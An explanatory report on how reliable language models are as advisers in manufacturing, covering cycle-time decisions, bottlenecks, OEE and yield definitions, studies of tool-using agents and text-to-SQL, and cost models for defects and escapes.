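# Reliability of language models as advisers on industrial operations

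## What plants ask language models, and how the advice can be wrong

Managers, engineers and technicians in factories ask language models about their work. These are general-purpose AI programs, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that take in text and write text in reply. A model acts as an adviser when it recommends an action and a person decides whether to take it. The questions can come from almost any part of a plant. Aghaei and Ansari (2026), in *Foundation language models through the lens of manufacturing*, reviewed 84 studies and sorted the applications into seven functions: planning, production, material handling, engineering, quality, maintenance and warehousing. It is less clear how much of this use has become routine. Holmes (2026), in *AI manufacturing must start with workers*, cites a 2025 Deloitte survey of 600 executives at large companies, 29 percent of whom reported using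 AI or machine learning at the level of a facility or network, but that category includes much more than language models.

Operators sometimes ask for information that is already in a document. Holmes's examples are a maintenance record, a quality requirement and the reason a procedure changed. Other requests are for a decision about how to run the plant, which the operator can't look up.

### One request from a moulding shop

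In a hypothetical example, a supervisor tells a chatbot that a moulding machine makes a part every 30 seconds and asks whether to cut that to 27. An injection moulding machine forces molten plastic into a mould, holds it there until the part is cool enough to keep its shape, and ejects it. The time the machine takes to make one part is its cycle time. The machine makes 120 parts an hour at 30 seconds and 133 at 27, so the shorter cycle would raise throughput, the number of parts completed per hour, by 13 if nothing else changed.

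The machine is one station on a line. A station is a place where one step of the work happens, and a line is the sequence of stations that each part passes through. After moulding, a worker might fit a metal clip to the part, and another might check it. The bottleneck is the station whose capacity limits the output of the whole line, so speeding up any other station does not increase what the plant can ship.

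Saving the three seconds can also reduce quality, because they have to come out of some step, probably cooling, and a part that leaves the mould too warm can warp. A part that fails at least one requirement is defective. Inspection, which checks parts against their requirements, catches some defective parts, and the plant either throws them away (scrap) or repairs them (rework). A defective part that passes inspection and reaches the customer is an escape. Escapes tend to cost the plant more, since it may have to pay for returns, for sorting through stock and for any damage the part caused in the customer's product.

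A sound answer therefore depends on facts the supervisor did not type: where the bottleneck is, how many parts fail at 27 seconds, how many of those failures inspection catches, and what each failure costs.

### How a model answers with and without tools

The chatbot can answer anyway. *Human-in-the-loop and large language models in smart manufacturing* (Sadeqi Bajestani, Mun and Kim, 2026) describes a language model as generating text from patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. That writing includes plenty about injection moulding, so the reply can mention cooling time, warping and bottlenecks where they are relevant without containing any facts about the supervisor's machine.

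Ideally the model would ask for the missing facts, or say that it cannot tell. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual methods of training and grading reward guessing instead. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess can gain a point but never lose one, so developers who tune a model to score well on such tests are tuning it to guess. This argument concerns language models in general, and only tests on factory questions can establish how often a model guesses about a factory.

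A plain chatbot works only from its training and the text of the conversation. Many products now add tools, such as a program that runs code, a search through the plant's documents or a query to its production database. The model receives the question and a description of the tools, then writes either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run one of them. Ordinary software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a final answer. A model that calls tools over several steps before it answers is an agent. For the moulding machine, an agent could fetch last month's inspection records, run code to compare the defects at different cycle times, and base its recommendation on the output.

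In *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents*, a 2026 study from the University of Michigan and General Motors, Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues use "orchestration" for the part of the work the model still does itself: choosing which tools to call, on which items and in what order, when to stop, and how to combine the results. Tools do the arithmetic and supply real data, which deals with two large weaknesses of the plain chatbot. They also introduce a new kind of mistake, the orchestration error, in which every tool returns a correct value but the agent's answer is still wrong.

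### Five kinds of failure

Some of the advice is wrong because of bad arithmetic. If a machine makes 120 parts an hour and its cycle is shortened by 10 percent, a chatbot might add 10 percent to the output and give 132 an hour, when the correct figure is 133. That error is harmless, but the same kind of mistake in a longer calculation may not be. *How Can Large Language Models Help Humans in Design and Manufacturing?* (2023) reported that GPT-4, then a leading model, had trouble with basic calculations for placing the path of a cutting tool. Anyone with a calculator can catch this kind of error, and a model that runs code can mostly avoid it.

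Checking the arithmetic will not reveal a wrong or unstated metric definition. For example, a chatbot might tell a supervisor that yield will stay at 98 percent without mentioning that this figure counts reworked parts as good. If the plant reports first-pass yield, the share of parts that are good without rework, its figure for the same shift could be 91 percent. Both figures would be correct, but the supervisor would be comparing two different measures.

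Missing costs and constraints do more damage, because they can reverse the recommendation. The chatbot recommends a 27-second cycle to gain 13 parts an hour, but its advice doesn't account for the clip-fitting station, which needs 29 seconds per part. Shortening the cycle from 30 seconds to 27 moves the bottleneck from the moulding machine to the clip station, so the line completes 124 parts an hour, only four more than before. The other nine pile up between the two stations each hour, and a small rise in scrap or in defects that escape inspection could cost more than the four extra parts are worth.

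The next kind of error is a process fact that the model has invented, or one that is true in general but false for the case at hand. For example, a chatbot may state that a plastic part needs only 12 seconds of cooling, when that figure has no source or holds for a thinner part. The 2023 study of GPT-4 found that the model could describe what injection moulding and other processes are capable of, but sometimes gave incorrect information about them. *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026) still names plausible but unsupported technical content as a difficulty for safety-critical manufacturing. The generic fact is probably harder to catch than the invented one. A supervisor who looks up an invented number will not find it, but may find a generic one in a handbook and feel reassured.

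Last, an agent can calculate correctly from incomplete data. It might report that 1 percent of parts failed in an earlier run at 27 seconds when its query returned only the day shift. Ajenifujah and colleagues found agents making a similar mistake. In July 2026 they connected six models to a monitoring system for ultrasonic welding, which joins metal parts by vibrating them under pressure, and asked questions about small batches of welds. They then reviewed the logs of 72 attempts. Fifteen had failed, all through orchestration, and in ten of those the agent had never retrieved the value that the answer depended on. For one question, the agent had to find the first of eight welds for which the system no longer rated the welding tool as new. The model gpt-4.1 loaded all eight records in a row, but the software kept only the last one, so the model read the rating for that weld alone. It then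 named the first weld on the list, and it gave the same wrong answer in all three runs.

The researchers point out that a technician would have no reason to doubt that answer, since it names a real weld from the right batch. The error is visible only in the log of tool calls. In production, a wrong weld number or count can lead to scrap, a defect that gets past inspection, or an unplanned stop.

### The strongest models, and the age of the tests

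In December 2026 the strongest models on sale, judged by general ability, are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon close behind. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked Neon third, behind the other two, on 18 November. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a record score of 174 for Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability from the research group Epoch AI. Artificial Analysis' index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general questions (Artificial Analysis, October 2026), but none of its tests concerns running a plant.

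Tests that do concern plants tend to use older models. The welding study, which appeared in November 2026, tested six models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 from Anthropic, and o4-mini, gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini from OpenAI. None of them is among the three leaders above. The choice of models also affected the result, because the two GPT-4.1 models produced 13 of the 15 failures. Neither has a reasoning mode, a setting in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

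Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, separate three causes of this gap in the research literature: time passes between a model's release and the test, researchers often pick a cheaper model when the same company sells a better one, and many papers leave out settings such as whether the reasoning mode was on. Across 12,668 papers, the median study used a model 10.45 points below the best one available at the time of the test, on the same Epoch index, and the gap was growing by about four points a year. The 10.45-point figure should be treated with caution because Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the test dates. In the 746 papers that stated a date, the median gap was 3.52 points. Only 18.4 percent of the papers they could read in full gave a date.

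Publication adds its own delay, only part of which comes from peer review. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 published evaluations of language models. Of the 2026 publications that tested a model with an identifiable successor, 97 percent came out after the successor's release. For about four in five of the journal articles published after a successor's release, the successor was already out when the journal received the manuscript.

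Gabashvili's sample leans heavily towards health, and Gringras and Salahshoor cover medicine, law, coding, education and science, so neither study measures the lag in manufacturing. The lag is unlikely to be shorter there, because an experiment in a plant needs machines, materials and permission.

An old failure is therefore weak evidence about a current model, and the only way to find out how weak is to rerun the test. Improvements in models should also reduce some of the five kinds of failure faster than others. Better models will probably get the arithmetic right, but they will still have no reliable way to supply the defect rate at 27 seconds if nobody has measured it.

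### What each kind of evidence can show

Calculation shows what follows from given inputs, but it cannot supply the inputs. If the clip station needs 29 seconds a part, the line cannot complete more than 124 parts an hour, so any model that predicts 133 is wrong.

A written test counts how many questions with known answers a model gets right. It can show that a model does the sum, or recalls the fact, when the question contains everything needed, but real work is messier. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, note that such tests often keep to tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them. They gave models real tasks from their own organisation, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the best two scored 65 percent on average in October 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra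 at real work?*, then tried six models, including the two in the title, and none met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees. The percentages do not apply to factories because these are office tasks, but there are the same reasons to distrust a high test score in a factory.

Experiments on plant data show whether an agent finds the right records and combines them properly. Ajenifujah and colleagues asked only questions whose answers a short program could compute, so that they could grade without human judgement. They left out open-ended advice, such as an answer to "Should we run at 27 seconds?" A correct grade in their study means only that the agent reported the monitoring system's output faithfully, and that output could itself be wrong about the metal. The part of the system that judged whether the metal surface was clean was right 57 percent of the time when the researchers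 tested it on tool conditions missing from its training data.

Comparing the advice with physical results closes that gap. Somebody moulds parts at the recommended temperature, pressure, speed or cooling time and measures them. The finding holds for that machine, mould and material, but is less certain for others. Sadeqi Bajestani and colleagues propose building a similar check into the system, using live sensor data to validate each recommendation and a person to oversee it. They present the design as a summary of the literature and say that nobody has validated it.

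In a simulation, the model runs a factory that exists only in software. Researchers can observe hundreds of decisions that no real plant would let them test, such as whether the model keeps shipping to meet a target while defects increase. The results depend on the costs and defect rates the researchers set.

Field observation records how people in working plants use AI. *'It can outthink me'* (Hsu, 2026), for example, reports on its use at GE Appliances for US public radio. Observation can reveal uses that no researcher thought to test. But when output improves, an observer usually cannot separate the software's effect from that of a new machine or a better shift.

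A supervisor can test a change in cycle time from 30 to 27 seconds by alternating between the two on the same machine with the same material, and counting scrap, rework and good parts at each speed. But a short trial may produce too few defects for a reliable comparison. One eight-hour shift at 27 seconds makes about 1,070 parts, so a defect rate of 1 percent would produce about 11 defective parts and a rate of 1.5 percent about 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Defective parts that reach customers take longer to count, because the plant learns of them only when a customer complains.

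## How the same production records give different metric values

There is usually more than one accepted way to turn a plant's counts of scrap, rework and good parts into a metric. Suppose the moulding machine has a shift of 420 planned minutes, runs for 378 of them and stands still for the other 42. It makes 680 parts: 646 are good first time, 20 fail but are good after rework, and 14 are scrapped. A manager who asks a language model about this shift could get an OEE of 77, 79 or 85 percent, or a cycle time of anything from 30 seconds to 3.5 hours, without any mistake in the model's arithmetic.

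### Overall equipment effectiveness

Overall equipment effectiveness, or OEE, compares the good parts a machine made with the number it would have made at full speed, without stops or bad parts, in the planned time. It is the product of three rates:

- Availability = running time ÷ planned time = 378 ÷ 420 = 90.0 percent
- Performance = ideal cycle time × parts made ÷ running time = 30 × 680 ÷ 22,680 seconds = 89.9 percent
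- Quality = good parts ÷ parts made = 646 ÷ 680 = 95.0 percent

The product is 77 percent. Running time and parts made cancel out, so OEE also equals ideal cycle time × good parts ÷ planned time, and each of those three inputs can be interpreted in different ways.

A plant that counts the 20 reworked parts as good has 666 good parts and an OEE of 79 percent. The "ideal" cycle might be the machine's best time of 30 seconds, or the planners' standard time of 33 seconds, which allows for small hold-ups. With 33 seconds, and only 646 parts counted as good, OEE is 85 percent. If the plant counts a 20-minute mould change as planned downtime instead of a stoppage, planned time falls to 400 minutes and the original OEE of 77 percent rises to 81 percent.

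The choice of cycle time can also change what a model recommends. With a 30-second ideal cycle, performance is 90 percent, which suggests that the machine is losing output to slow running. With a 33-second standard cycle, performance is 99 percent, so an adviser would look elsewhere for lost output.

The international standard for these metrics is ISO 22400-2, *Automation systems and integration* (2014). The OPC Foundation, which publishes specifications for exchanging data between industrial machines, bases its own metrics on it. *KPI Calculation* uses the standard's definitions and has separate terms for produced, good, rework and scrap quantities. The formula in *Calculation of the OEE* has the same three factors, but performance is called "effectiveness" and uses the planned run time per item. A plant that plans on 33 seconds per item could therefore follow the formula and report 85 percent,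 while a neighbour using the machine's best cycle reports 77 percent. The planned run time and the planned busy time usually come from the plant's production or business software, so a model that can read only the machine's data is missing two of the five inputs.

Naming the standard helps, but it may not identify which calculation was used. According to the vendor Fabrico, an annex to the standard contains an alternative OEE calculation. ISO's members are also considering a draft second edition of *Automation systems and integration*, which will replace the 2014 edition.

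### Yields, defect rates and process capability

The shift's first-pass yield, which counts only parts that were good without rework, is 646 ÷ 680, or 95.0 percent. Final yield also counts reworked parts as good, so it is 666 ÷ 680, or 97.9 percent. Rolled throughput yield is the product of the first-pass yields at every step on a line. If clip-fitting has a first-pass yield of 98 percent and packing 99 percent, the line's rolled throughput yield is 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99, or 92.2 percent. That is roughly the chance that a part gets through all three steps without rework or scrap, if failure at one step doesn't make failure at another more likely.

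Defect rates depend on whether the plant counts bad parts or the things wrong with them. The shift produced 34 defective parts, which is 50,000 per million. Defects per million opportunities (DPMO) has a different denominator:

DPMO = defects ÷ (parts × opportunities for a defect per part) × 1,000,000

If 34 of 680 parts have one defect each, and each part could fail in five ways, the number of defects per million opportunities (DPMO) is 34 ÷ 3,400 × 1,000,000, or 10,000. An engineer who lists ten opportunities per part instead of five halves the figure to 5,000. A model that interprets 10,000 DPMO as "1 percent of parts are defective" understates the share of defective parts by a factor of five.

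Process capability compares the spread of a measurement with the limits that the customer allows:

Cpk = the smaller of (upper limit − mean) ÷ 3σ and (mean − lower limit) ÷ 3σ

In the formula for Cpk, σ is the standard deviation estimated from the variation within small groups of parts made close together. Ppk has the same formula but uses the standard deviation of all the measurements, so it also includes any drift between groups, for example as the mould warms up. Suppose a hole must measure 20.00 mm, give or take 0.30, and the mean is 20.06. If the standard deviation is 0.05 mm within groups and 0.08 mm overall, Cpk is 1.60 and Ppk is 1.00. A customer who requires at least 1.33 would accept the parts based on Cpk but reject them based on Ppk. A model that receives only a column of measurements, without the order or grouping of the parts, can calculate Ppk but not Cpk, even if it labels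 the result Cpk.

### Cycle time, takt time and lead time

"Cycle time" is probably the most treacherous term of all, because people use it for at least four quantities:

| Meaning | Calculation for this shift | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Time the machine needs for one part | Machine setting | 30 seconds |
| Running time per part | 22,680 seconds ÷ 680 | 33.4 seconds |
| Planned time per part | 25,200 seconds ÷ 680 | 37.1 seconds |
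| Time a part spends on the line | 340 parts in process ÷ 97.1 parts per hour | 3.5 hours |

The difference matters when someone compares cycle time with takt time, the available production time divided by the number of parts customers want in that time. If they want 700 parts per shift, takt time is 25,200 seconds ÷ 700, or 36 seconds. A model that uses a cycle time of 30 or 33.4 seconds will report that the machine is keeping up. With a cycle time of 37.1 seconds, the machine is falling behind, and the shift ended with 666 parts fit to ship.

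The 3.5 hours in the table come from Little's law, under which the average number of parts in process equals average throughput multiplied by the average time each part spends in process. With 340 parts in process and a throughput of 97.1 an hour, the average time is 340 ÷ 97.1. The law holds for long-run averages on a line where parts leave about as fast as they arrive. It would give a misleading time for a line like the one in the earlier example, where nine parts an hour pile up in front of the clip station.

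Lead time usually means the time from a customer's order to delivery, so it includes any wait before production starts. Some plants use the term for the 3.5 hours on the line.

### How much written definitions help

A model typically answers questions from a company database by writing a query in SQL, the standard database language. It can see the names of the tables and columns, but a column name like "good parts" doesn't show whether the column includes reworked parts. Unless someone has written that down, the model has to guess.

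Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, tested whether models answer questions about a database more accurately when given a written explanation of its measures and conventions. They asked Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the same 100 questions about a sample retail database. Each model answered once with only the database structure and once with a short explanatory document written by an analyst. On the 99 gradable questions, the models scored 45.5 to 50.5 percent without the document and 67.7 to 68.7 percent with it. The choice of model made no significant difference in either condition.

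In one common mistake, models without the document added up the database's daily stock counts from every date, which made the stock about 1,000 times too large. The same mistake would be easy to make in a factory. If a plant counted its 340 parts in process once an hour for seven hours, adding the counts would give 2,380 parts, and the time on the line calculated with Little's law would be 24.5 hours instead of 3.5.

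The gain of about 20 points may be an overestimate, since the test deliberately included questions that depended on the database's conventions. Rumiantsau and Fokeev also work for Cube, which sells software for managing such definitions.

Written definitions help less when the answer also depends on other things, such as which records a user may see. In *GROUND*, Pillai (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 in July 2026 on 100 questions about invented car-dealer data, 82 of which required a query. Given only the database structure, the model got none of the 82 right. This is weak evidence about its ability, because nobody could have guessed the definitions from the column names. For example, "service revenue" left out several kinds of work. With written definitions, the model got 50 percent right. It got 95 percent right when it also had rules about which dealers each user could see, and software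 checked every query against the definitions and rules and sent errors back.

Pillai then repeated the test with 40 questions on real complaints to the US vehicle-safety regulator. The score was 65 percent without definitions, 68 percent with them and 100 percent with the full system. Definitions reduced the rate at which queries left out a required filter from 73 percent to zero. But the overall score barely rose because a third of the queries still returned data that the user was not allowed to see.

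Some companies store their definitions in software as a semantic layer, which *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes as a formal mapping between business terms and the database. The model chooses a metric and the software writes the query. dbt Labs (2026), which sells such a layer, tested it on 11 insurance questions, running each 20 times. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026) reports that on lightly prepared data the layer scored 72.7 percent, against 64.5 percent for models that wrote their own SQL. The layer answered the questions that its definitions covered and failed on the rest, which is safer than giving a wrong number because a manager will notice a missing one sooner.

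None of these tests used manufacturing data. The closest manufacturing equivalent is an experiment at Bosch, described in *Enhancing Manufacturing Knowledge Access with LLMs and Context-aware Prompting* (Monka, Grangel-González and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4 wrote queries for 17 questions about production lines, and three experts rated the results. Adding fuller descriptions of the concepts in the data raised the correctness ratings by 13.9 percent on average. The word "equipment" could cause errors because it covered plants, lines and stations in the data model but meant machines to the staff. However, the example questions are about things like the number of stations on a line, not yield or OEE.

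In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) gave four open models nine tasks from the records of a real air-handling plant of the kind that serves industrial dry rooms. Each task had a plausible misreading built in. Giving the models names and units instead of raw addresses raised the share of trials that avoided the misreading by 54.6 percentage points, and adding a written account of the plant raised it by another 19.8 points. The second gain came almost entirely from tasks whose answer was in that account.

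Small models are less reliable. *Benchmarking Local LLMs for Natural-Language-to-SQL Querying in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (Bhetwal, Bastakoti and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that can run on a laptop, using 60 questions about an invented drug plant's database. One of the best, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, wrote queries that passed the automatic checks for 88 percent of the questions, but the overlap between the rows it returned and the correct rows averaged only 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study did not compare definitions, so it can't show how much of the gap better definitions would close.

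### Whether models mention an ambiguity or ask about it

A missing definition would matter less if models pointed it out. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) tested whether they do in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, using 204 sets of three requests. In each set, one request left part of a calculation open, and the other two were identical except that each specified a different way of doing that part. One set asked for the average rental price of films per day, which could mean the average of each film's daily price or the average price divided by the average rental length.

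Plants face the same choice when they average a yield over shifts. Suppose a night shift makes 100 parts, 80 of them good first time. Averaging its 80 percent with the day shift's 95 percent gives 87.5 percent, but the two shifts together made 726 good parts out of 780, which is 93.1 percent.

The four models, tested in November 2026, answered 80 to 98 percent of the spelled-out requests correctly. They did much worse on the open requests, even though the prompt told them to state their assumptions and supply a query for any other reasonable reading. Among the sets where a model could calculate both versions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave both in 58 percent, GPT-6 Sol in 48 percent, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 31 percent and GPT-6 Luna in 15 percent. Depending on the model, the response mentioned that there was a choice in only 38 to 70 percent of all sets. The larger model from each company gave both versions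 about two to three times as often as the smaller one, so today's leading models may do better.

Counting was one of the hardest cases. Xu and colleagues cite a question from BIRD, a widely used test of database queries, about how many bank accounts had made a certain kind of transaction. The official answer is 2,260, which counts every matching record, but only 55 different accounts made those transactions. Similarly, if a factory database has three rework entries for one part, a query could count three reworked parts instead of one.

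Ambiguous questions also make test scores harder to interpret. On 79 BIRD questions with two valid readings, the models' accuracy rose from 25 to 57 percent when Xu and colleagues accepted answers to either reading. The welding benchmark of Ajenifujah and colleagues also contained an ambiguous statistic.

*ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) let ten models ask a simulated user up to three questions before answering. The models mistook about half of the ambiguous requests for clear ones and asked questions about ambiguous requests in only 15 percent of conversations. When the researchers told the models what kind of ambiguity each request contained, that rate rose to 80 percent. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the only proprietary model tested, it rose from 3 percent to 60 percent.

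Models answered ambiguous requests more accurately when they could ask the user for clarification. On one of the two question sets, when told the kind of ambiguity, they got 20.3 percent of these requests right if they had to answer at once and 64.6 percent if they could ask. They scored 72.4 percent when they were given the user's meaning from the start. The simulated user could always clarify what it meant, but a real supervisor may not know whether the plant's yield figure includes rework.

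### Putting the definition before the number

The obvious remedy is to specify the formula, the time base, the treatment of rework and the data source before calculating the metric. For the example shift, a request might read: "Calculate OEE as ideal cycle time × good parts ÷ planned time. Use an ideal cycle time of 30 seconds and a planned time of 420 minutes. Count only parts that were good without rework, and take the quantities from the inspection table."

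All four parts of the remedy have a counterpart in the retail test by Rumiantsau and Fokeev. Their document gave formulas for measures such as gross margin. It also fixed the date from which to count back "last quarter". The data ended in 2009, so models without the document searched from the present day and found nothing. The document listed records to leave out of certain totals, much as a plant might leave out reworked parts, and it named the table to use for "sales". The experiment supports using the four parts together, but it did not measure them separately, and no one in these studies tried them on OEE or yield.

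It is also safer for the plant to write the definition than to rely on the model to supply one. In tests by Xu and colleagues, when the models' answers included an interpretation of the request, it matched the query at least 99 percent of the time, so a stated definition is worth reading. But the answers often did not mention that another interpretation was possible.

The best way to add the definition is to append a sentence to the original request and leave the rest unchanged. Xu and colleagues found that this worked as well as a request that was specific from the start, with about 81 percent of answers correct. Having a model rewrite the request lowered accuracy by 8.5 to 10.5 percentage points, mostly because the new version kept the definition but dropped some other requirement.

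The definition should also be in the text given to the model with the question. When Joo and Kim instead provided the air-handling plant's documents through a search tool, the models used the tool in only 21 of 108 trials. Their average score was 0.60, compared with 0.78 when the prompt included the plant description. An optional folder of metric definitions may therefore help very little.

Ordinary software can calculate the metrics that a plant uses every day. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes an agent with a dedicated function for computing OEE and a copy of the company's OEE procedure. The model then doesn't have to supply the formula, but someone still has to decide what goes into it.

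A model given a list of approved metrics can still invent others. When Pillai asked for a "year-over-year change" that nobody had defined, Claude Opus 4.8 made up a formula in all three runs, despite the definitions and automatic checks. If no definition exists, the model can give every reasonable version, such as "OEE is 77 percent, or 79 percent if reworked parts count as good." In simulated conversations, Xu and colleagues found that this approach took 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking a clarifying question first.

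Even with the analyst's document, the models in the retail test got nearly a third of the answers wrong. Before a plant relies on a model to calculate its OEE, it should have the model recalculate a few shifts that someone has already worked out by hand, including one with a lot of rework.

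## When a faster cycle costs more than it saves

A chatbot can use the right formula and definitions and still recommend the wrong cycle time if it leaves out a cost. In the moulding example, cutting the cycle from 30 seconds to 27 lowers the machine cost per part by 10 percent. The effect on the cost per good part depends on how many parts fail and how many of those reach customers.

### The cost of a good part

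The cost of a conforming part, meaning one that is not defective, is:

Cost per conforming part = (machine cost per part + material + expected escape cost) ÷ (1 − defect rate)

Expected escape cost = defect rate × share missed by inspection × cost per escape

The plant pays for every part it makes, good or bad, so dividing by the share of good parts spreads the cost of the bad ones over the rest. The formula assumes the plant scraps every defective part it finds. It counts no income from escapes, so the cost per escape excludes any refund.

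Suppose the machine costs $90 an hour, material costs $0.60 a part, and inspection misses 10 percent of defective parts, with each one it misses costing $200. Shortening the cycle from 30 seconds to 27 raises the share of defective parts from 1 percent to 2 percent.

| | 30 seconds, 1% defective | 27 seconds, 2% defective |
|---|---|---|
| Machine cost per part | $0.750 | $0.675 |
| Material | $0.600 | $0.600 |
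| Expected escape cost | $0.200 | $0.400 |
| Cost per part made | $1.550 | $1.675 |
| Cost per conforming part | $1.57 | $1.71 |
| The same without escapes | $1.36 | $1.30 |

The faster cycle saves 7.5 cents of machine time per part but adds 20 cents of expected escape cost. Leaving out escapes makes the faster cycle look cheaper, so a chatbot given only the hourly rate, the material cost and the scrap rates would calculate correctly and still recommend the more expensive cycle.

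The faster cycle breaks even when the defect rate *d* is about 1.35 percent, the value at which (0.675 + 0.60 + 20*d*) ÷ (1 − *d*) equals $1.57. That is only about four more defective parts per eight-hour shift than at 1 percent.

The cost of an escape is often the hardest number to get, but a rough figure may be enough. With the defect rates in the table, the slower cycle is cheaper whenever an escape costs more than about $61 on average. A quality manager who doesn't know whether the average is $150 or $300 can still tell that the slower cycle is cheaper. Last year's complaints may be a poor guide to the average, though, because a single recall can cost more than years of ordinary returns.

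Researchers have used similar models. *Homogenization and Clustering as a Non-Statistical Methodology to Assess Multi-Parametrical Chain Problems* (2015) includes a defect rate for each production stage, inspection that misses some defective units, and a cost when those units reach the customer. In *Effects of operating speed on production quality and throughput*, Owen and Blumenfeld (2008) modelled the effects of rework, repair and scrap, and concluded that a faster system does not necessarily produce more if quality falls. Much of the research on line speed leaves out these effects on quality. *Assembly line balancing considering stochastic task times and production defects* (2025) reports that very few studies of line balancing, which means dividing the work evenly between stations, take defects into account. A language model's training data therefore probably contains much more about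 speeding up a line than about how the extra speed affects quality.

### When the bottleneck changes the answer

A faster cycle can earn more even when each part costs more to make. If the moulding machine is the bottleneck and customers will buy every good part, the faster cycle increases sales.

At 30 seconds per cycle, the machine makes 118.8 good parts an hour at a cost of $186: $90 for the machine, $72 for material and $24 in expected escapes. At 27 seconds and 2 percent defective, it makes 130.7 good parts an hour at a cost of $223. The extra 11.9 good parts cost $37.33, or about $3.15 each, so the faster cycle earns more only when the price per part is above about $3.15. At a price of $5, the plant earns $430 an hour at 27 seconds and $408 at 30. At a price of $2, it earns $38 an hour at 27 seconds and $52 at 30.

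If another station is the bottleneck, the extra speed adds no sales. The moulding machine has to stop once waiting parts fill the storage space in front of the bottleneck, as *LineFlow* (2025), a paper on simulating production lines, describes. The saving in machine cost may also disappear, because the plant usually pays for the machine whether it is moulding or waiting. Without the machine cost, a good part costs $0.81 with a 30-second cycle and $1.02 with a 27-second cycle. The faster cycle can then be profitable only if the plant has another use for the free machine time.

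Many real lines fall between these two cases. On the line described earlier, the clip station needs 29 seconds per part, so only the first of the three seconds cut from the cycle adds output. Cutting the other two can still add defects. If inspection comes after the clip station, each bad moulding also takes up 29 seconds of the bottleneck's time.

Running a machine at full speed can slow the rest of the plant. *When slower is faster* (2015) describes a packaging plant with a central machine that often broke down, so the staff ran it at full speed whenever it worked. This filled the buffer so much that the whole plant ran inefficiently.

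Besides the location of the bottleneck, the defect rates, the share that inspection misses and the cost of an escape, an adviser therefore needs to know:

- how many seconds the bottleneck needs per part
- whether customers would buy more good parts, and at what price
- whether the faster pace would make inspectors miss more defective parts
- the cost of material, and whether the plant can rework a failed part
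- whether the plant would save money or make something else in the machine time it frees.

A supervisor can find most of these facts in the plant's records or ask a colleague, but nobody can look up the defect rate at a speed the machine has never run.

### Why defects can rise with speed

Plastic shrinks as it cools. The mould walls hold the part's shape until the machine ejects it. After that, the part shrinks freely as it finishes cooling, and it warps if some areas shrink more than others. Cooling usually takes 60 to 80 percent of the cycle, or 18 to 24 seconds of a 30-second cycle.

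*Effect of Cooling Time on Demoulding Temperature, Shrinkage and Warpage* (Kleinsorge, Ollig-Gaul and Hopmann, 2026) tested nine cooling times on a polypropylene housing, from 0 to 18 seconds after the machine stopped pressing plastic into the mould. The average temperature of the ejected part fell from 122°C with no extra cooling to 52°C with 18 seconds. Shrinkage and warping also fell, but each extra second helped less than the one before. The parts varied more when the cooling time was short.

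The experiment can't establish a defect rate because the researchers measured only five parts at each setting and deliberately shortened the pressing phase, which made all the parts shrink more. It does suggest that three seconds of cooling matter much more when the cooling time is already short than when it is longer than necessary.

Earlier experiments that Kleinsorge and colleagues review found similar results. In one, warping of polypropylene parts fell almost linearly as cooling time rose from 5 to 15 seconds, then stayed level up to 30. In another, increasing cooling time from 12 to 28 seconds reduced warping by up to 70 percent. But in a simulation of ABS, a different plastic, changing the cooling time between 15 and 25 seconds explained only 3 percent of the variation in warping. Formulas don't resolve the disagreement either, since a comparison of 26 references found many of them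 inconsistent.

A steady increase in warping can cause a sudden increase in defects, because a part fails only when its warping exceeds a limit. Suppose the customer accepts up to 0.50 mm of warping, and the parts vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.05 mm. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the defect rate is 0.003 percent when the average is 0.30 mm, 0.13 percent at 0.35 mm, 2.3 percent at 0.40 mm and 16 percent at 0.45 mm. The first of these increases would not be noticeable in a month of inspection records, but the last would be obvious. A supervisor who has taken three seconds off the cycle without trouble might reasonably predict that taking off three more would cause none either, and so might a language model that sees only those records.

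Other processes that need waiting time may behave similarly. For a lacquering line described in *Improving production process performance thanks to neuronal analysis* (2013), a neural network predicted many more defects when the drying time was too short. The plant had not yet confirmed the prediction on the real line.

In machining, where a tool cuts the part out of metal, the link runs through wear. Taylor's tool-life equation relates cutting speed, the speed at which the metal moves past the tool, to the time the tool lasts:

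V × Tⁿ = C

V is the cutting speed, T is the tool's life, and n and C are constants that engineers find by experiment. The smaller n is, the more sharply tool life falls as speed rises. *Study of Wear, Stress and Vibration Characteristics of Silicon Carbide Tool Inserts* gives typical values of n for three tool materials, from which the effect of cutting 10 percent faster follows:

| Tool material | n | Loss of tool life at 10% higher speed |
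|---|---|---|
| High-speed steel | 0.10–0.15 | 47–61% |
| Carbide | 0.20–0.25 | 32–38% |
| Ceramic | 0.6–1.0 | 9–15% |

A rule such as "running 10 percent faster shortens tool life by a third" is therefore about right for carbide but badly wrong for the other two.

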